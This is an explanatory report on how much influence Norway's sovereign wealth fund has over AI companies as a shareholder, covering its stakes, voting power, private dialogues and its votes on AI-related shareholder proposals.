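# Norway's sovereign wealth fund as a shareholder in AI companies: how much influence it has on AI governance

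## The fund, its stakes in AI companies and its means of influence

The Government Pension Fund Global, Norway's state-owned investment fund, is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. Norway has paid surplus oil and gas income into it since 1996. The fund invests only abroad, to avoid overheating the Norwegian economy. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) by NRK, Norway's public broadcaster. *Noruega* (2026), in the Portuguese business newspaper Jornal Económico, gives the value as about $2.3 trillion.

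Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank that runs the fund, has roughly 72 percent of it in shares. NBIM's web page *The fund* (2017), with figures for June 2026, reports that the fund holds shares in about 7,100 companies and owns an average of 1.5 percent of all listed companies. Because the world's most valuable companies now include those that build AI systems and the chips they run on, NBIM is a sizeable shareholder in Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, the owner of Google.

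People disagree about what a shareholder like the fund can do about AI. NBIM relies mostly on private conversations with boards. Some investors think shareholders achieve more when they act in groups and in public. Sceptics think shareholders of any kind have little influence over the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Much of the disagreement is about how many votes the fund has and whether it could ever sell its shares.

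### Owner, manager and mandate

Legally, the fund belongs to the Norwegian people, and the government and the Storting, Norway's parliament, act for them. The Storting passed the statute that governs the fund, and the finance ministry sets the terms of management in a mandate. Norges Bank, the central bank, carries out the mandate through Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). According to *The investments*, part of NBIM's half-year report for 2026, the ministry deposits kroner with Norges Bank, which then invests in its own name. Microsoft and Meta therefore deal with a foreign central bank as their shareholder.

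Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) must seek the highest possible return after costs, at an acceptable level of risk, and must manage the fund responsibly within that objective. According to NBIM's report *Responsible investment 2025*, the mandate also requires its work as a responsible investor to start from the long-term goal that the companies it owns fit a world of net zero emissions. The report describes no comparable goal for AI. NBIM has to justify anything it asks of an AI company by the effect on long-term returns.

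A financial mandate can accommodate a good deal of concern about AI, provided somebody at NBIM makes the financial case for it. NBIM holds that the fund's return depends on sustainable economic and social development and on markets that work. An investor with a stake in nearly every listed company would lose money on its other holdings if one company seriously damaged the wider economy.

### The stakes, and the votes that come with them

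The table gives the fund's holdings in five of the main AI companies on 30 June 2026.

| Company | Value, billion kroner | Value, billion dollars | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 612 | 61.8 | 1.28% |
| Alphabet | 499 | 50.5 | 1.17% |
| Microsoft | 347 | 35.1 | about 1.3% |
| Amazon | 315 | about 31.8 | – |
| Meta | 169 | 17.1 | 1.19% |

The kroner values are NBIM's own. Most of the dollar values and percentages come from *The Allocation Nobody Made* (2026) by Universal Asset Owners, a newsletter for large investors that worked from NBIM's published holdings file. The dollar value for Amazon was converted at the same exchange rate. The percentage for Microsoft is less certain because it comes from AllMind AI, a market-news site, though the site's rounded figures for Nvidia and Apple match the holdings file. Norges Bank's US filing for the same date, reproduced in Agent402's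 *Norges Bank 13F holdings*, has higher values ($65.2 billion for Nvidia, for instance), so figures from the two lists should not be combined.

Together the five holdings come to 1,942 billion kroner, about 12 percent of the fund's investments in shares. In the chip supply chain, the fund also had 332 billion kroner in the chipmaker TSMC, 232 billion in Broadcom and 175 billion in ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Where NBIM publishes or others report the percentage, each holding is only a little over one percent of the company, so no board needs NBIM's support to win a shareholder vote.

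The fund's share of the votes at Alphabet and Meta is even smaller than its share of the equity, because both companies have dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than ordinary investors. Alphabet's class A shares carry one vote each, its class B shares ten, and its class C shares none. The fund owns class A and class C shares.

Suppose a company has 500 class A shares with one vote each, 50 class B shares with ten votes each and 450 class C shares with no votes. That makes 1,000 shares and 1,000 votes. An investor who buys 2 percent of class A and 2 percent of class C holds 19 shares, 10 of them with a vote, and so owns 1.9 percent of the company but casts 1.0 percent of the votes. If class B shares carried one vote each, the same investor would cast 10 of 550 votes, or 1.8 percent, so the ten-vote shares cut its voting power nearly in half. The class C shares account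 for almost none of the loss, because the other outside investors hold them too.

Universal Asset Owners calculated from the holdings file that the fund owns 1.17 percent of Alphabet by value but has only 0.52 percent of the votes. Its $50.5 billion stake therefore has the same voting power as a $22 billion stake would if Alphabet had one vote per share. The fund's position in Meta is similar, with 1.19 percent of the value and 0.54 percent of the votes. Across its whole portfolio, the fund has $188 billion in companies where its share of the votes is smaller than its share of the value.

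### Why the fund keeps what the index contains

It is much harder for NBIM than for an ordinary investor to sell its shares in a company when it dislikes how the company behaves, at least with the largest companies, because of how the finance ministry measures NBIM's results.

The fund is measured against a benchmark index, a list of companies and weights based on the FTSE Global All Cap, a broad index of the world's listed shares. Each company's weight depends on the market value of its freely traded shares, with an adjustment that keeps North America somewhat below its share of the global market. Such an index can become concentrated without anyone deciding that it should. When Nvidia's price rises faster than the market, its weight increases, and the fund's holding grows with it even though NBIM has not bought any shares.

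The fund buys into newly listed companies in much the same way. SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 and joined the index ten days later. By 30 June the fund had 0.05 percent of the company and 0.01 percent of the votes. NBIM could not have bought shares earlier because its mandate generally bars it from investing in unlisted shares. OpenAI and Anthropic may follow the same route, since Norges Bank already includes both as future listings in its projections for the index.

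NBIM may depart from the index within limits, but in practice it stays close. Its tracking error, the typical size of the gap between the fund's return and the index's, was 0.38 percentage points over the twelve months to June 2026. Selling all its Nvidia shares, which made up 2.7 percent of the fund, and spreading the money over everything else would have been a huge bet on a single company, which NBIM's job does not normally involve. If Nvidia then beat the rest of the market by 30 percentage points in a year, the fund would end up about 0.8 points behind the index. That is more than three times the 0.24 points a year by which NBIM has beaten the index on average over the past ten years. If Nvidia did worse than the rest of the market, the fund would gain from the sale.

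Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), a letter the central bank sent to the finance ministry on 1 September 2026, covers, among other subjects, how far AI now dominates the index. Concentration has risen, mainly because of the US market and investors' expectations of AI. Technology companies made up 32.2 percent of the fund's shares at the end of June, but this understates the exposure to AI because investors also price many companies outside the sector on the gains they expect from it. In one of the bank's stress tests, AI fails to deliver the productivity that markets expect and the fund loses 35 percent of its value, or about 7,700 billion kroner at its September 2026 value.

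The ministry could limit the exposure by capping the weight of single companies or sectors. Norges Bank advised against this because a cap might make the fund miss the return on the companies with the best prospects, adds costs and complexity, and requires somebody to decide how much concentration is too much. A cap is also imprecise, since a company cap stops binding if the company splits in two, even though the fund's exposure is unchanged. The objection about lost returns is the weakest. In the bank's own model for 1994 to 2026, the tightest cap, at 0.25 percent per company, lowered the annual return only from 8.80 to 8.67 percent, and a cap of 3 percent raised it very slightly. The objections about precision and judgement are stronger. The bank concluded that the ministry must accept the risk as a feature of an index that follows the market.

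AI companies therefore have little reason to fear that NBIM will sell its shares. It will keep owning about one percent of each company for as long as the company stays large, whether or not it likes what the company does. Universal Asset Owners describes stewardship, the use of a shareholder's rights to influence how a company is run, as the substitute for selling when an investor is too big to sell out.

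### What NBIM can do with its shares

NBIM publishes expectations of companies on sustainability topics, position papers on corporate governance, and guidelines for its own voting. Most of these documents are meant for company boards and show them in advance how NBIM will judge them. NBIM added a statement on AI in 2023. It also scores companies' disclosures against some of its expectations and uses the scores to decide which companies to talk to and how to vote. The scores it reported for 2025 cover climate, human rights, corruption and nature, but not AI.

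Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) also held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in 2025. The largest group is routine meetings that companies request before their annual meetings, often to discuss executive pay. Governance or sustainability came up at 1,498 meetings, with capital management (863 meetings) far ahead of climate change (422). When NBIM has a concern of its own, it uses more targeted formats. It lists regular talks with the boards of its largest holdings, talks about net zero with big emitters, "risk-based" dialogues about problems that could cost the fund money, and dialogues under the fund's ethical guidelines. A worry about AI at Microsoft or Alphabet would fit most naturally into the board talks or a risk-based dialogue. NBIM conducted 66 risk-based dialogues in 2025 and met 165 companies at board level. Its portfolio has 7,100 companies, so board time is scarce, and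 NBIM has to weigh AI against the other topics it could raise.

Voting gives NBIM a formal say. In 2025 it voted on 108,325 items at 10,873 shareholder meetings and followed the board's recommendation on 94 percent of them. The items include director elections, executive pay and shareholder proposals. Shareholder proposals are requests that shareholders put on the ballot, and in the United States they usually do not bind the board. NBIM can also vote against directors it holds responsible for poor oversight. In 2025 it did so at 35 companies with heightened sustainability risks, at seven over social risks and at the rest over environmental ones.

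Since 2021 Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) has announced its votes five days before each meeting. The announcements may have more influence than the votes themselves, because other investors can still change theirs. NBIM says that others take notice. It is not yet known whether the announcements affect the results, and NBIM is studying this with researchers at two institutions in Lausanne. But NBIM does not organise support for its votes. It states in a notice attached to the published votes that it has not agreed them with any third party, and as a rule it does not collaborate with other investors on voting.

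NBIM also gives up some votes by lending shares to other market participants for income, since it cannot vote shares that are on loan. At the end of June 2026 it had lent about 8 percent of its shares by value. It keeps enough shares to vote at every meeting and can restrict lending before an important one. NBIM is more worried that shareholder rights are weakening around the world, according to the slides for Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026). It cites reduced voting rights and fewer chances to hold boards to account, and it counted half as many shareholder proposals on sustainability as before.

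NBIM can still sell a company when its stake is small enough. In a risk-based divestment, it sells a company, or declines to buy one that enters the index, because it sees a financial risk in how the company is run. It made 58 such decisions in 2025 and has made 633 since 2012, 39 of which it has reversed. Each one uses up some of the room NBIM has to depart from the index. The sums are modest. NBIM likes to give the example of a steel producer with a poor safety record, which it sold in 2018. By 2025 that decision had earned the fund 115 million kroner, less than a five-thousandth of the value of its Nvidia holding.

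Ethical exclusion usually began with a recommendation from the independent Council on Ethics, based on what a company makes, such as certain weapons or tobacco, or how it behaves. Norges Bank's executive board then decided and published its decision. An excluded company also left the benchmark index, so a rise in its share price no longer hurt NBIM's results relative to the benchmark. That made exclusion the more realistic way to sell out of a very large company. Norges Bank announced ten exclusions in 2025, before the government suspended new ones that November.

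Finally, NBIM gives its views to those who set market rules. In 2025 it answered 34 public consultations on company reporting, corporate governance, shareholder rights and disclosure about climate and nature. Only three of the replies went to bodies in the Americas, where most of the large AI companies are. NBIM also meets securities regulators and stock exchanges. It does not engage with members of parliament or foreign governments, hire lobbyists, make political donations or join coalitions that mainly target policymakers. NBIM is cautious because Norges Bank considers it more important than before that other countries see the fund as a purely financial investor. A state-owned fund that looks political risks new taxes, restrictions or even confiscation. NBIM can therefore comment to a US regulator on a rule about shareholder votes, but it will not lobby Congress for an AI safety law.

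## The case for private dialogue: what the fund asks of AI companies and whether it works

Because NBIM can hardly sell its shares in the large AI companies, it relies on talking to them. Carine Smith Ihenacho, its chief governance and compliance officer, defends this approach in a preface to NBIM's 2025 responsible investment report. She argues that the fund can be patient when other investors would not be, and that its size and permanence get it meetings with the people who run the companies. As a minority owner, NBIM tells directors what it thinks but does not micromanage boards or dictate operating decisions. It also explains its votes in public to try to influence other investors.

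Some evidence suggests that the public explanations matter. Ruediger Fahlenbrach and Nicolas Rudolf, researchers in Lausanne, are studying NBIM's vote announcements with Alexis Wegerich of NBIM. Their preliminary results show that opposition to a proposal rises by about 3 percentage points when NBIM announces that it will vote against it, according to NBIM's *Responsible investment 2024*. They also found that more directors left in the two years after elections in which NBIM had opposed proposals.

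Private meetings are harder to judge because outsiders must take NBIM's word for what it asked and what changed. NBIM's portfolio managers and governance staff regularly meet the chair or another leading director of each of the fund's largest holdings. NBIM named nine of these companies for 2024, including AstraZeneca, Exxon Mobil and Tesla. None of the five big AI companies is on the list, and AI is not among the topics, though the list is only a selection. Privacy is useful because a director can admit a weakness to a shareholder who will keep it quiet.

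### What NBIM asks of AI companies

NBIM published its statement on responsible AI in August 2023. Nicolai Tangen, NBIM's chief executive, and Smith Ihenacho wrote it with the corporate governance team. They expect AI to bring companies large gains but also "severe and uncharted risks", both for the companies and for the people their products affect. They write that all companies should handle AI responsibly, but that those that develop or own AI systems have a particular responsibility.

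One of the statement's three main parts covers board accountability. NBIM holds directors accountable for how a company develops and uses AI, and wants them to weigh the competitive pressure to deploy it quickly against the risks to people and society. It also expects the board to have enough expertise for the company's risks and to oversee AI policies in line with international guidelines such as the OECD's AI principles.

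On transparency, NBIM wants companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and how those systems fit human values and intentions. It also wants people to know when they are dealing with AI, and it wants companies to give auditors, regulators or other trusted outsiders enough information to verify a system and assess its risks. For frontier AI, this last request may be the most useful in the document, because shareholders cannot test a model themselves.

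The part on risk management comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. NBIM asks companies to evaluate the limits of their AI systems and what would happen if the systems failed, and to keep effective human oversight and control. It asks for additional controls on systems that could pose "particularly severe risks". It also wants independent verification and regular audits of AI systems and of companies' risk processes.

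Tangen and Smith Ihenacho also support regulation. They argue that a diversified investor gains from clear safety standards and certainty about who is liable for harm, and note that many experts and companies favour an international oversight body. They encourage AI developers to deal openly and constructively with regulators.

But NBIM sets no threshold at which a risk becomes particularly severe, no deadline for introducing controls or audits, and no consequence for a company that falls short. Nearly any large AI developer could already claim to comply. NBIM would answer that it tries not to prescribe, and in 2023 there was little settled practice. Its climate work shows that a minority owner can be more definite. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2023* says the fund expects every company in the portfolio to set a net zero target by 2040, and reports that it voted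 against directors at 22 companies that year on climate grounds.

The AI statement also has a lower status than the climate document. AI is not one of the ten topics on which NBIM has formal expectations, and NBIM classes the statement as a "view", its term for an opinion on a topical issue at a point in time. However, NBIM's formal expectations on consumer interests, released in the same month, focused heavily on AI, according to The Star's *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023).

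### What became of the AI dialogues

NBIM followed up quickly at first. In 2023 it sent its view to the boards of 60 of the fund's largest companies and joined an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability. AI came up in 631 of its 3,298 company meetings that year, compared with 177 meetings in 2022. These counts include every meeting where AI was discussed, and many of those conversations were presumably about business prospects. For its work on AI risks, NBIM chose three priorities: harm to children online, AI in healthcare, and board oversight at companies that develop AI models.

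Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM) *Thematic dialogues in 2024* lists two ongoing dialogues on AI, one with 15 technology and consumer companies and the other with 11 healthcare companies. In both, NBIM aimed to convey its view, understand how the companies governed AI and managed its risks, and encourage them to investigate and manage possible harm. The list does not name the companies, so it does not show whether Microsoft or Alphabet took part.

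In an interview that August, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024), Smith Ihenacho said boards need a shared understanding of AI rather than one expert. Together, members should know how the company uses AI, whether the risk is high or low, where customers encounter it and how open the company is about it. These are sensible questions for a bank or a retailer, but a developer of frontier AI faces harder ones, such as what test result would make it hold back a model and who outside the company may check. The 2023 statement gives NBIM grounds to ask these harder questions, but its published accounts of the dialogues do not go into that detail.

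The 2025 report does not describe either dialogue, and its breakdown of meetings by topic does not include AI. AI appears mainly as a tool for NBIM's own staff, who use language models to screen companies on the day they enter the share portfolio and to flag possible fraud, corruption or forced labour. NBIM also discussed AI at Arendalsuka, a yearly festival of public debate in Norway.

The lack of an AI category proves little by itself, because the 2023 list didn't have one either, even though the fund held 631 meetings about AI that year. The nearest category is data privacy, where meetings fell from 50 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The 2023 numbers come from Norges Bank Investment Management's Norwegian-language slides, *Ansvarlig forvaltning 2023* (2024).

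| Company meetings that covered | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 50 | 25 | 16 |
| Children's rights | 32 | 17 | 14 |
| Consumer interests | 178 | 157 | 97 |
| Human rights | 121 | 111 | 84 |
| Climate change | 812 | 727 | 422 |
| All company meetings | 3,298 | 3,313 | 3,198 |

NBIM held almost as many meetings in 2025 as in 2023 but discussed every sustainability topic in the table at fewer of them, so the drop in data privacy meetings is part of a wider decline. More importantly, the companies it met about data privacy made up 12 percent of the fund's shares by value in 2024 but only 3 percent in 2025. The five big AI companies alone made up about 12 percent in mid-2026, so NBIM cannot have discussed data privacy with most of them in 2025.

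The fund may still have talked to these companies about AI under another heading. "Other governance topics" came up at 319 meetings in 2025, and NBIM no longer reports by theme on its dialogues with groups of companies, which is how it had reported its AI talks. Any AI talks could also be among that year's risk-based dialogues. NBIM's web page on its current types of dialogue, *Engaging with companies*, does not mention AI.

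Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) has committed to reporting more than this. In *Sustainability due diligence*, it says it sets objectives for each dialogue, tracks the outcomes and shares information about progress. For a review of its climate work, it used ten language models to search the notes of 31,971 company meetings for those that dealt with climate. The same method could show how often NBIM raised AI risks, and with whom.

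The clearest product of the 2023 priorities is guidance for companies on reporting their effects on children's rights in the digital world, which NBIM and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, developed together and released in 2025. UNICEF had found meaningful disclosure on the subject in only 27 percent of the 195 company reports it reviewed. The priority on board oversight at AI developers has produced nothing comparable.

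Tangen's own public message has leaned towards AI adoption. In 2023 he told reporters that companies ignoring AI would "disqualify themselves as being complete morons", though he also wanted them to use it in the right way. Puls Biznesu's *Szef największego funduszu świata o rewolucji AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 he was arguing that a company should replace a chief executive who does not understand what AI can do. An AI company that heard both messages could reasonably conclude that NBIM worries more about slow adoption than about weak controls.

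### NBIM's test of its own dialogue

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) has published no test of its AI dialogues, but it has tested its climate dialogues. For its *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025), NBIM started with 253 dialogues about net zero emissions and excluded companies that already had a target or lacked data, which left 59 companies. It then counted how many of them had adopted a credible net zero target by May 2025. A target counted as credible if the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate targets, had approved it or if it met NBIM's own criteria.

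NBIM compared the engaged companies with two groups it had not engaged. The first group consists of peers from the same industry and country, matched on size and emissions. The second consists of high emitters just below NBIM's cutoff for engagement. NBIM counted the second group's targets from three different starting dates.

| Group | Companies | Adopted a target |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged by NBIM | 59 | 17% |
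| Matched peers | 59 | 7% |
| High emitters, counted from April 2023 | 46 | 2% |
| High emitters, counted from January 2023 | 48 | 4% |
| High emitters, counted from October 2021 | 55 | 16% |

The difference nearly disappears if the count starts in October 2021. That start date puts NBIM at a disadvantage because it had begun talks with only 12 of its 59 companies by then, so the high emitters had longer to act. Starting in 2023 favors NBIM too much. Seven of the 55 high emitters set targets before January 2023 and are excluded from the later counts, while any of NBIM's early companies that did the same still count as successes.

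The matched peers are the fairest comparison, because NBIM chose each one from companies that had no target when it began talking to the engaged company. The percentages correspond to ten companies against four. If dialogue made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples but here ignores the matching. The result is weak evidence that NBIM's dialogue works.

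Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) acknowledges that it cannot separate its own effect from pressure by regulators, competitors and other shareholders. Climate Action 100+, a large investor coalition that presses big emitters, was also engaging 17 percent of the companies NBIM was engaging, but only 7 percent of the matched peers. NBIM's one detailed example has the same problem. In September 2023, NBIM told a North American steel producer that it expected a net zero target and asked for a meeting. Days before the meeting, the company announced a target and a detailed transition plan. NBIM had been talking to the company for years and may have helped, but such a plan probably took longer to prepare than the two months since NBIM's request.

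Setting a target also does not guarantee that a company will meet it. NBIM looked for an effect on emissions but had too little data to draw a conclusion. Outside research that it cites is somewhat more encouraging. Derrien and colleagues found in 2024 that engagement on climate risk led more companies to adopt science-based targets and disclose more, but that companies cut emissions only from their own operations and the energy they buy.

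NBIM also graded its own progress on 867 objectives across the 253 dialogues. It recorded full or partial success for 83 percent of the objectives about conveying its views, 60 percent of those about understanding a company, and 22 percent of those about changing a company's policy or targets. Most of its objectives in the AI dialogues were of the first two kinds, so it could report good progress on AI without any company changing its practice.

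None of the 59 companies was in technology. In NBIM's own grading of the wider set of climate dialogues, technology was the weakest sector, with success on 29 percent of objectives and no progress on 46 percent. Most other sectors had success rates between 54 and 68 percent. Climate is also an easier subject for this sort of pressure, because a net zero target is public, outside bodies check it, and many investors want the same thing. AI developers have no equivalent single commitment to adopt. The engagements in the study had also lasted 783 days on average, long enough for an AI developer to release several generations of models.

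### What NBIM can do when talking fails

On other subjects, NBIM has gone further when private talks stalled. In 2024 it filed shareholder proposals asking three US energy companies to set emission targets. It withdrew two after the companies promised to disclose more. The third, at the pipeline company Kinder Morgan, went to a vote and won about 31 percent support, and the company then promised to pay attention to climate risks. These gains are small, and none of the three companies agreed to the target NBIM asked for, but they suggest that a company makes concessions more readily when it can see what NBIM will do next.

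NBIM can also make much more specific requests. In 2025 it began a dialogue with the mining companies Rio Tinto and South32 about a bauxite mine in the Brazilian Amazon. It asked that the mine adopt a leading environmental and social standard, restore nature effectively and report more openly, and it sent staff to the site. In an equivalent dialogue with an AI company, NBIM might ask for an outside audit of a particular model by a particular date.

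The dialogue at the mine grew out of the fund's ethical guidelines, which treat exclusion as the last resort. In 2025, Norges Bank excluded Bolloré, a French group with an interest in Cameroonian palm oil plantations where workers had suffered abuse. In October 2026, nearly a year after the government suspended new exclusions, an expert committee recommended giving Norges Bank more responsibility for following up on companies in the portfolio (*Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, NHH Bulletin, 2026). If the government agrees, even more will depend on how well NBIM's private dialogue works.

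## The case for public pressure: investor coalitions, AI proposals and how the fund voted

Investors who campaign in public doubt that private talks are enough, because a company can listen to a shareholder for years and change nothing without outsiders knowing. A shareholder proposal makes the board answer in writing, and the vote shows how many other owners are dissatisfied. Most proposals lose, but campaigners hope that a large minority vote will embarrass directors into acting. They also hope that investors too small to get a meeting will be heard if they file together.

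### The campaign at Alphabet

In 2026 Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, led a campaign of this kind at Alphabet. Proposal 11 asked the board for a public report on gaps in the company's control over data in Google's services and cloud, including how those gaps could help governments with surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. Zevin made its case to other shareholders in *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026). In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to pursue AI for weapons and surveillance. It sells cloud and AI services to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus, and Zevin cites press reports that Google may know little about how such customers use them. Alphabet also does not disclose which contracts go to the board for review, or what would make the board step in.

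More than 40 investors joined. According to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, they managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion in Alphabet shares. That is 0.05 percent of the company. NBIM, whose stake was about 23 times as large, announced that it would vote for the proposal. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Fortune that this answered the charge of "a handful of investors picking on Alphabet".

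Alphabet replied that its privacy framework and existing disclosures were enough. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser guided by Jewish values, urged shareholders to vote against the proposal because they thought it singled out Israel. The request names no country, though Project Nimbus is prominent in the supporting argument, alongside US immigration enforcement and Saudi Arabia.

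The proposal won 744 million votes, or 6.0 percent, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The analysis puts independent support at about 18.5 percent, leaving out the ten-vote shares that insiders hold. If NBIM voted all its shares, it cast roughly 74 million of the votes in favour. The coalition's own shares carried at most about 6 million. Nearly nine-tenths of the support therefore came from other investors, so a small group can find allies well beyond its own holdings. It is unclear how many of them the campaign persuaded, since some would have voted yes anyway. A 2025 proposal at Alphabet about human rights checks in conflict areas had already won 4.5 percent, according to tallies on Equibles, a site that reproduces company filings.

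### How NBIM compares with other investors

*AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a survey by the US shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, counts NBIM among the leaders on AI, along with Legal & General (L&G), a large British asset manager, and Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers. L&G and NBIM have both published separate expectations on AI. L&G's are more specific in places. L&G wants companies to name a director or committee accountable for AI risk and to train the board on the subject at least once a year.

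Railpen is clearer about consequences. It will consider voting against the director responsible if a company's AI has had an "egregious social impact" and its governance is inadequate. San Francisco's and Vermont's public pension funds have similar policies, but these apply only once poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders.

NBIM does vote against directors at AI companies, for other reasons. In December 2025 it opposed Satya Nadella's re-election at Microsoft because he is both chair and chief executive. At Meta in May 2026 it withheld its vote from John Elkann, who had attended at least 70 percent of meetings, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment* (2026). NBIM backed every director at Alphabet and at the data-analytics company Palantir, and voted for more disclosure at both.

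The biggest US asset managers, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have said the least about AI. Majority Action, which wants investors to do more about AI, found that none of the 25 largest US managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds mentioned AI in their voting policies, a finding that is easy to check. The biggest managers matter here because they have far more votes than NBIM. BlackRock alone had 2.5 percent of the votes at Alphabet, nearly five times NBIM's share.

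Some investors prefer to talk to companies, as NBIM does. CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, spoke to 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effects on their workers. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, concentrates on smaller software companies, where it gets better access to managers than it would at a very large one.

Other investors talk to companies as a group. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental record, hosts an investor coalition on ethical AI that has pressed the largest technology companies since 2022. The coalition's leaders, the asset managers Amundi, Fidelity International, Boston Common and Candriam, ask companies to publish ethical principles for AI, show how they apply them to products, govern AI properly and assess its effects on human rights, especially in high-risk uses. These requests overlap heavily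 with NBIM's 2023 statement and have the same weakness, which is that a company can publish a good deal without changing any product.

Small investors file many of the proposals. Catholic congregations led proposals at Microsoft and Palantir, and the United Church of Canada's pension plan was behind one at Alphabet on board oversight of AI. Conservative groups also file proposals, and larger institutions occasionally do. Boardroom Alpha, a corporate governance data firm, lists one from the Illinois state treasurer and a Schroders fund that asked Meta to publish its voting results by share class. NBIM filed its own climate proposals in 2024, so it could presumably file one on AI.

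Some investors in Palantir went further than NBIM. The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir* reports that the Dutch pension fund ABP and the Norwegian manager Storebrand had both sold their shares. NBIM kept its shares and voted for a human rights review. Even that can undermine an investor's effort to look purely financial. A news report carried by ThePrint described the vote as a sign of the fund's "growing politicization".

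### NBIM's tests and its votes

NBIM applies three tests to a sustainability proposal. The proposal must address a material risk or an issue that matters for the sector. The company must have a significant gap in how it manages or reports that risk, and NBIM may consider whether it is improving. The request must be reasonable, so it cannot impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods, unrealistic deadlines or targets.

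The table shows how NBIM applied the tests at four companies, with its published reasons shortened.

| Meeting and proposal | NBIM's vote | NBIM's reason | Total support | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft, December 2025** | | | | |
| Report on countries with human rights concerns | For | Reporting falls short | over 27% | – |
| Assess human rights due diligence | Against | No significant gap | over 26% | – |
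| AI training data; AI censorship; AI for oil and gas (three proposals) | Against | No significant gap | – | – |
| **Meta, May 2026** | | | | |
| Privacy assessment of AI chatbots | For | Reporting falls short | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Human rights due diligence | For | Reporting falls short | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Antisemitism and hate online | For | Reporting falls short | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| AI training data | Against | No significant gap | 10.2% | 32.9% |
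| Data centres and climate goals | Against | No significant gap | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| **Palantir, June 2026** | | | | |
| Human rights impact assessment | For | Reporting falls short | – | 56% |
| **Alphabet, June 2026** | | | | |
| Proposal 11, on data and government use | For | Reporting falls short | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| AI-generated misinformation | For | Reporting falls short | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight in audit committee's charter | Against | No significant gap | 3.7% | 11.5% |
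| AI training data | Against | No significant gap | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Data centres and climate goals | Against | No significant gap | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Water use and AI | Against | No significant gap | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The Meta percentages come from Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* (2026), a newsletter post that took the counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and removed Mark Zuckerberg's votes. The Microsoft and Palantir figures come from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement in support of a proposal at Microsoft. Microsoft has no founder with extra votes, so its totals don't need this correction. At Meta, NBIM backed five of the ten shareholder proposals. The two not in the table asked for equal voting rights and for vote results by share class.

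The two human rights votes at Microsoft are hard to reconcile. NBIM backed a proposal about Microsoft's operations in countries such as Saudi Arabia, where the company is building a data centre, and opposed one that followed reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's products for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft had already disabled some of the services involved, so NBIM may have thought the company was dealing with the problem, though NBIM did not say so. The split led to two news reports that were both correct but seemed to contradict each other. On 30 November 2025 Fouche and Adomaitis reported for Reuters that the fund would vote against Microsoft's management on human rights, while Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, reported for Bloomberg that the fund was backing Microsoft on human rights.

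Politics may have played a part. US lawmakers had criticised the fund for selling its shares in Caterpillar over Israel's use of the company's bulldozers, and Norway had just paused the work of the Council on Ethics. But NBIM's votes at Palantir and Alphabet six months later suggest that it doesn't avoid everything to do with Israel, because both companies' work for Israel was part of the controversy.

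Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) gives the same standard paragraph for each proposal it backs on these subjects, without naming the gap it found. Other investors are more specific. Railpen's *PRE-declaration* (2026) explains over two pages why Meta should publish results by share class. Even in a short entry in the voting database of PRI, an investor network, the Italian asset manager Anima explains what it hoped to learn from Alphabet's Proposal 11. If a public vote is meant to show a board what its owners want, NBIM's standard paragraph makes its votes less useful than they could be.

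The fund's vote against the charter proposal at Alphabet is the hardest to reconcile with its 2023 statement, which holds boards accountable for AI. The fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), saw no significant gap. Alphabet had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which supports that view, but the committee met only once that year, and Zevin complains that neither its charter nor the audit committee's mentions AI. A reasonable objection to the proposed remedy was that audit committees already have a lot to do. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, suggests this may have put some shareholders off, but NBIM did not give it as its reason.

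The AI proposals with the most independent support at Alphabet and Meta were about training data, and Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) opposed both. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, had asked for reports on the risks of improperly using outside data to build AI. NBIM also opposed a proposal on AI data sourcing at Microsoft's December 2024 meeting, but supported one on AI misinformation.

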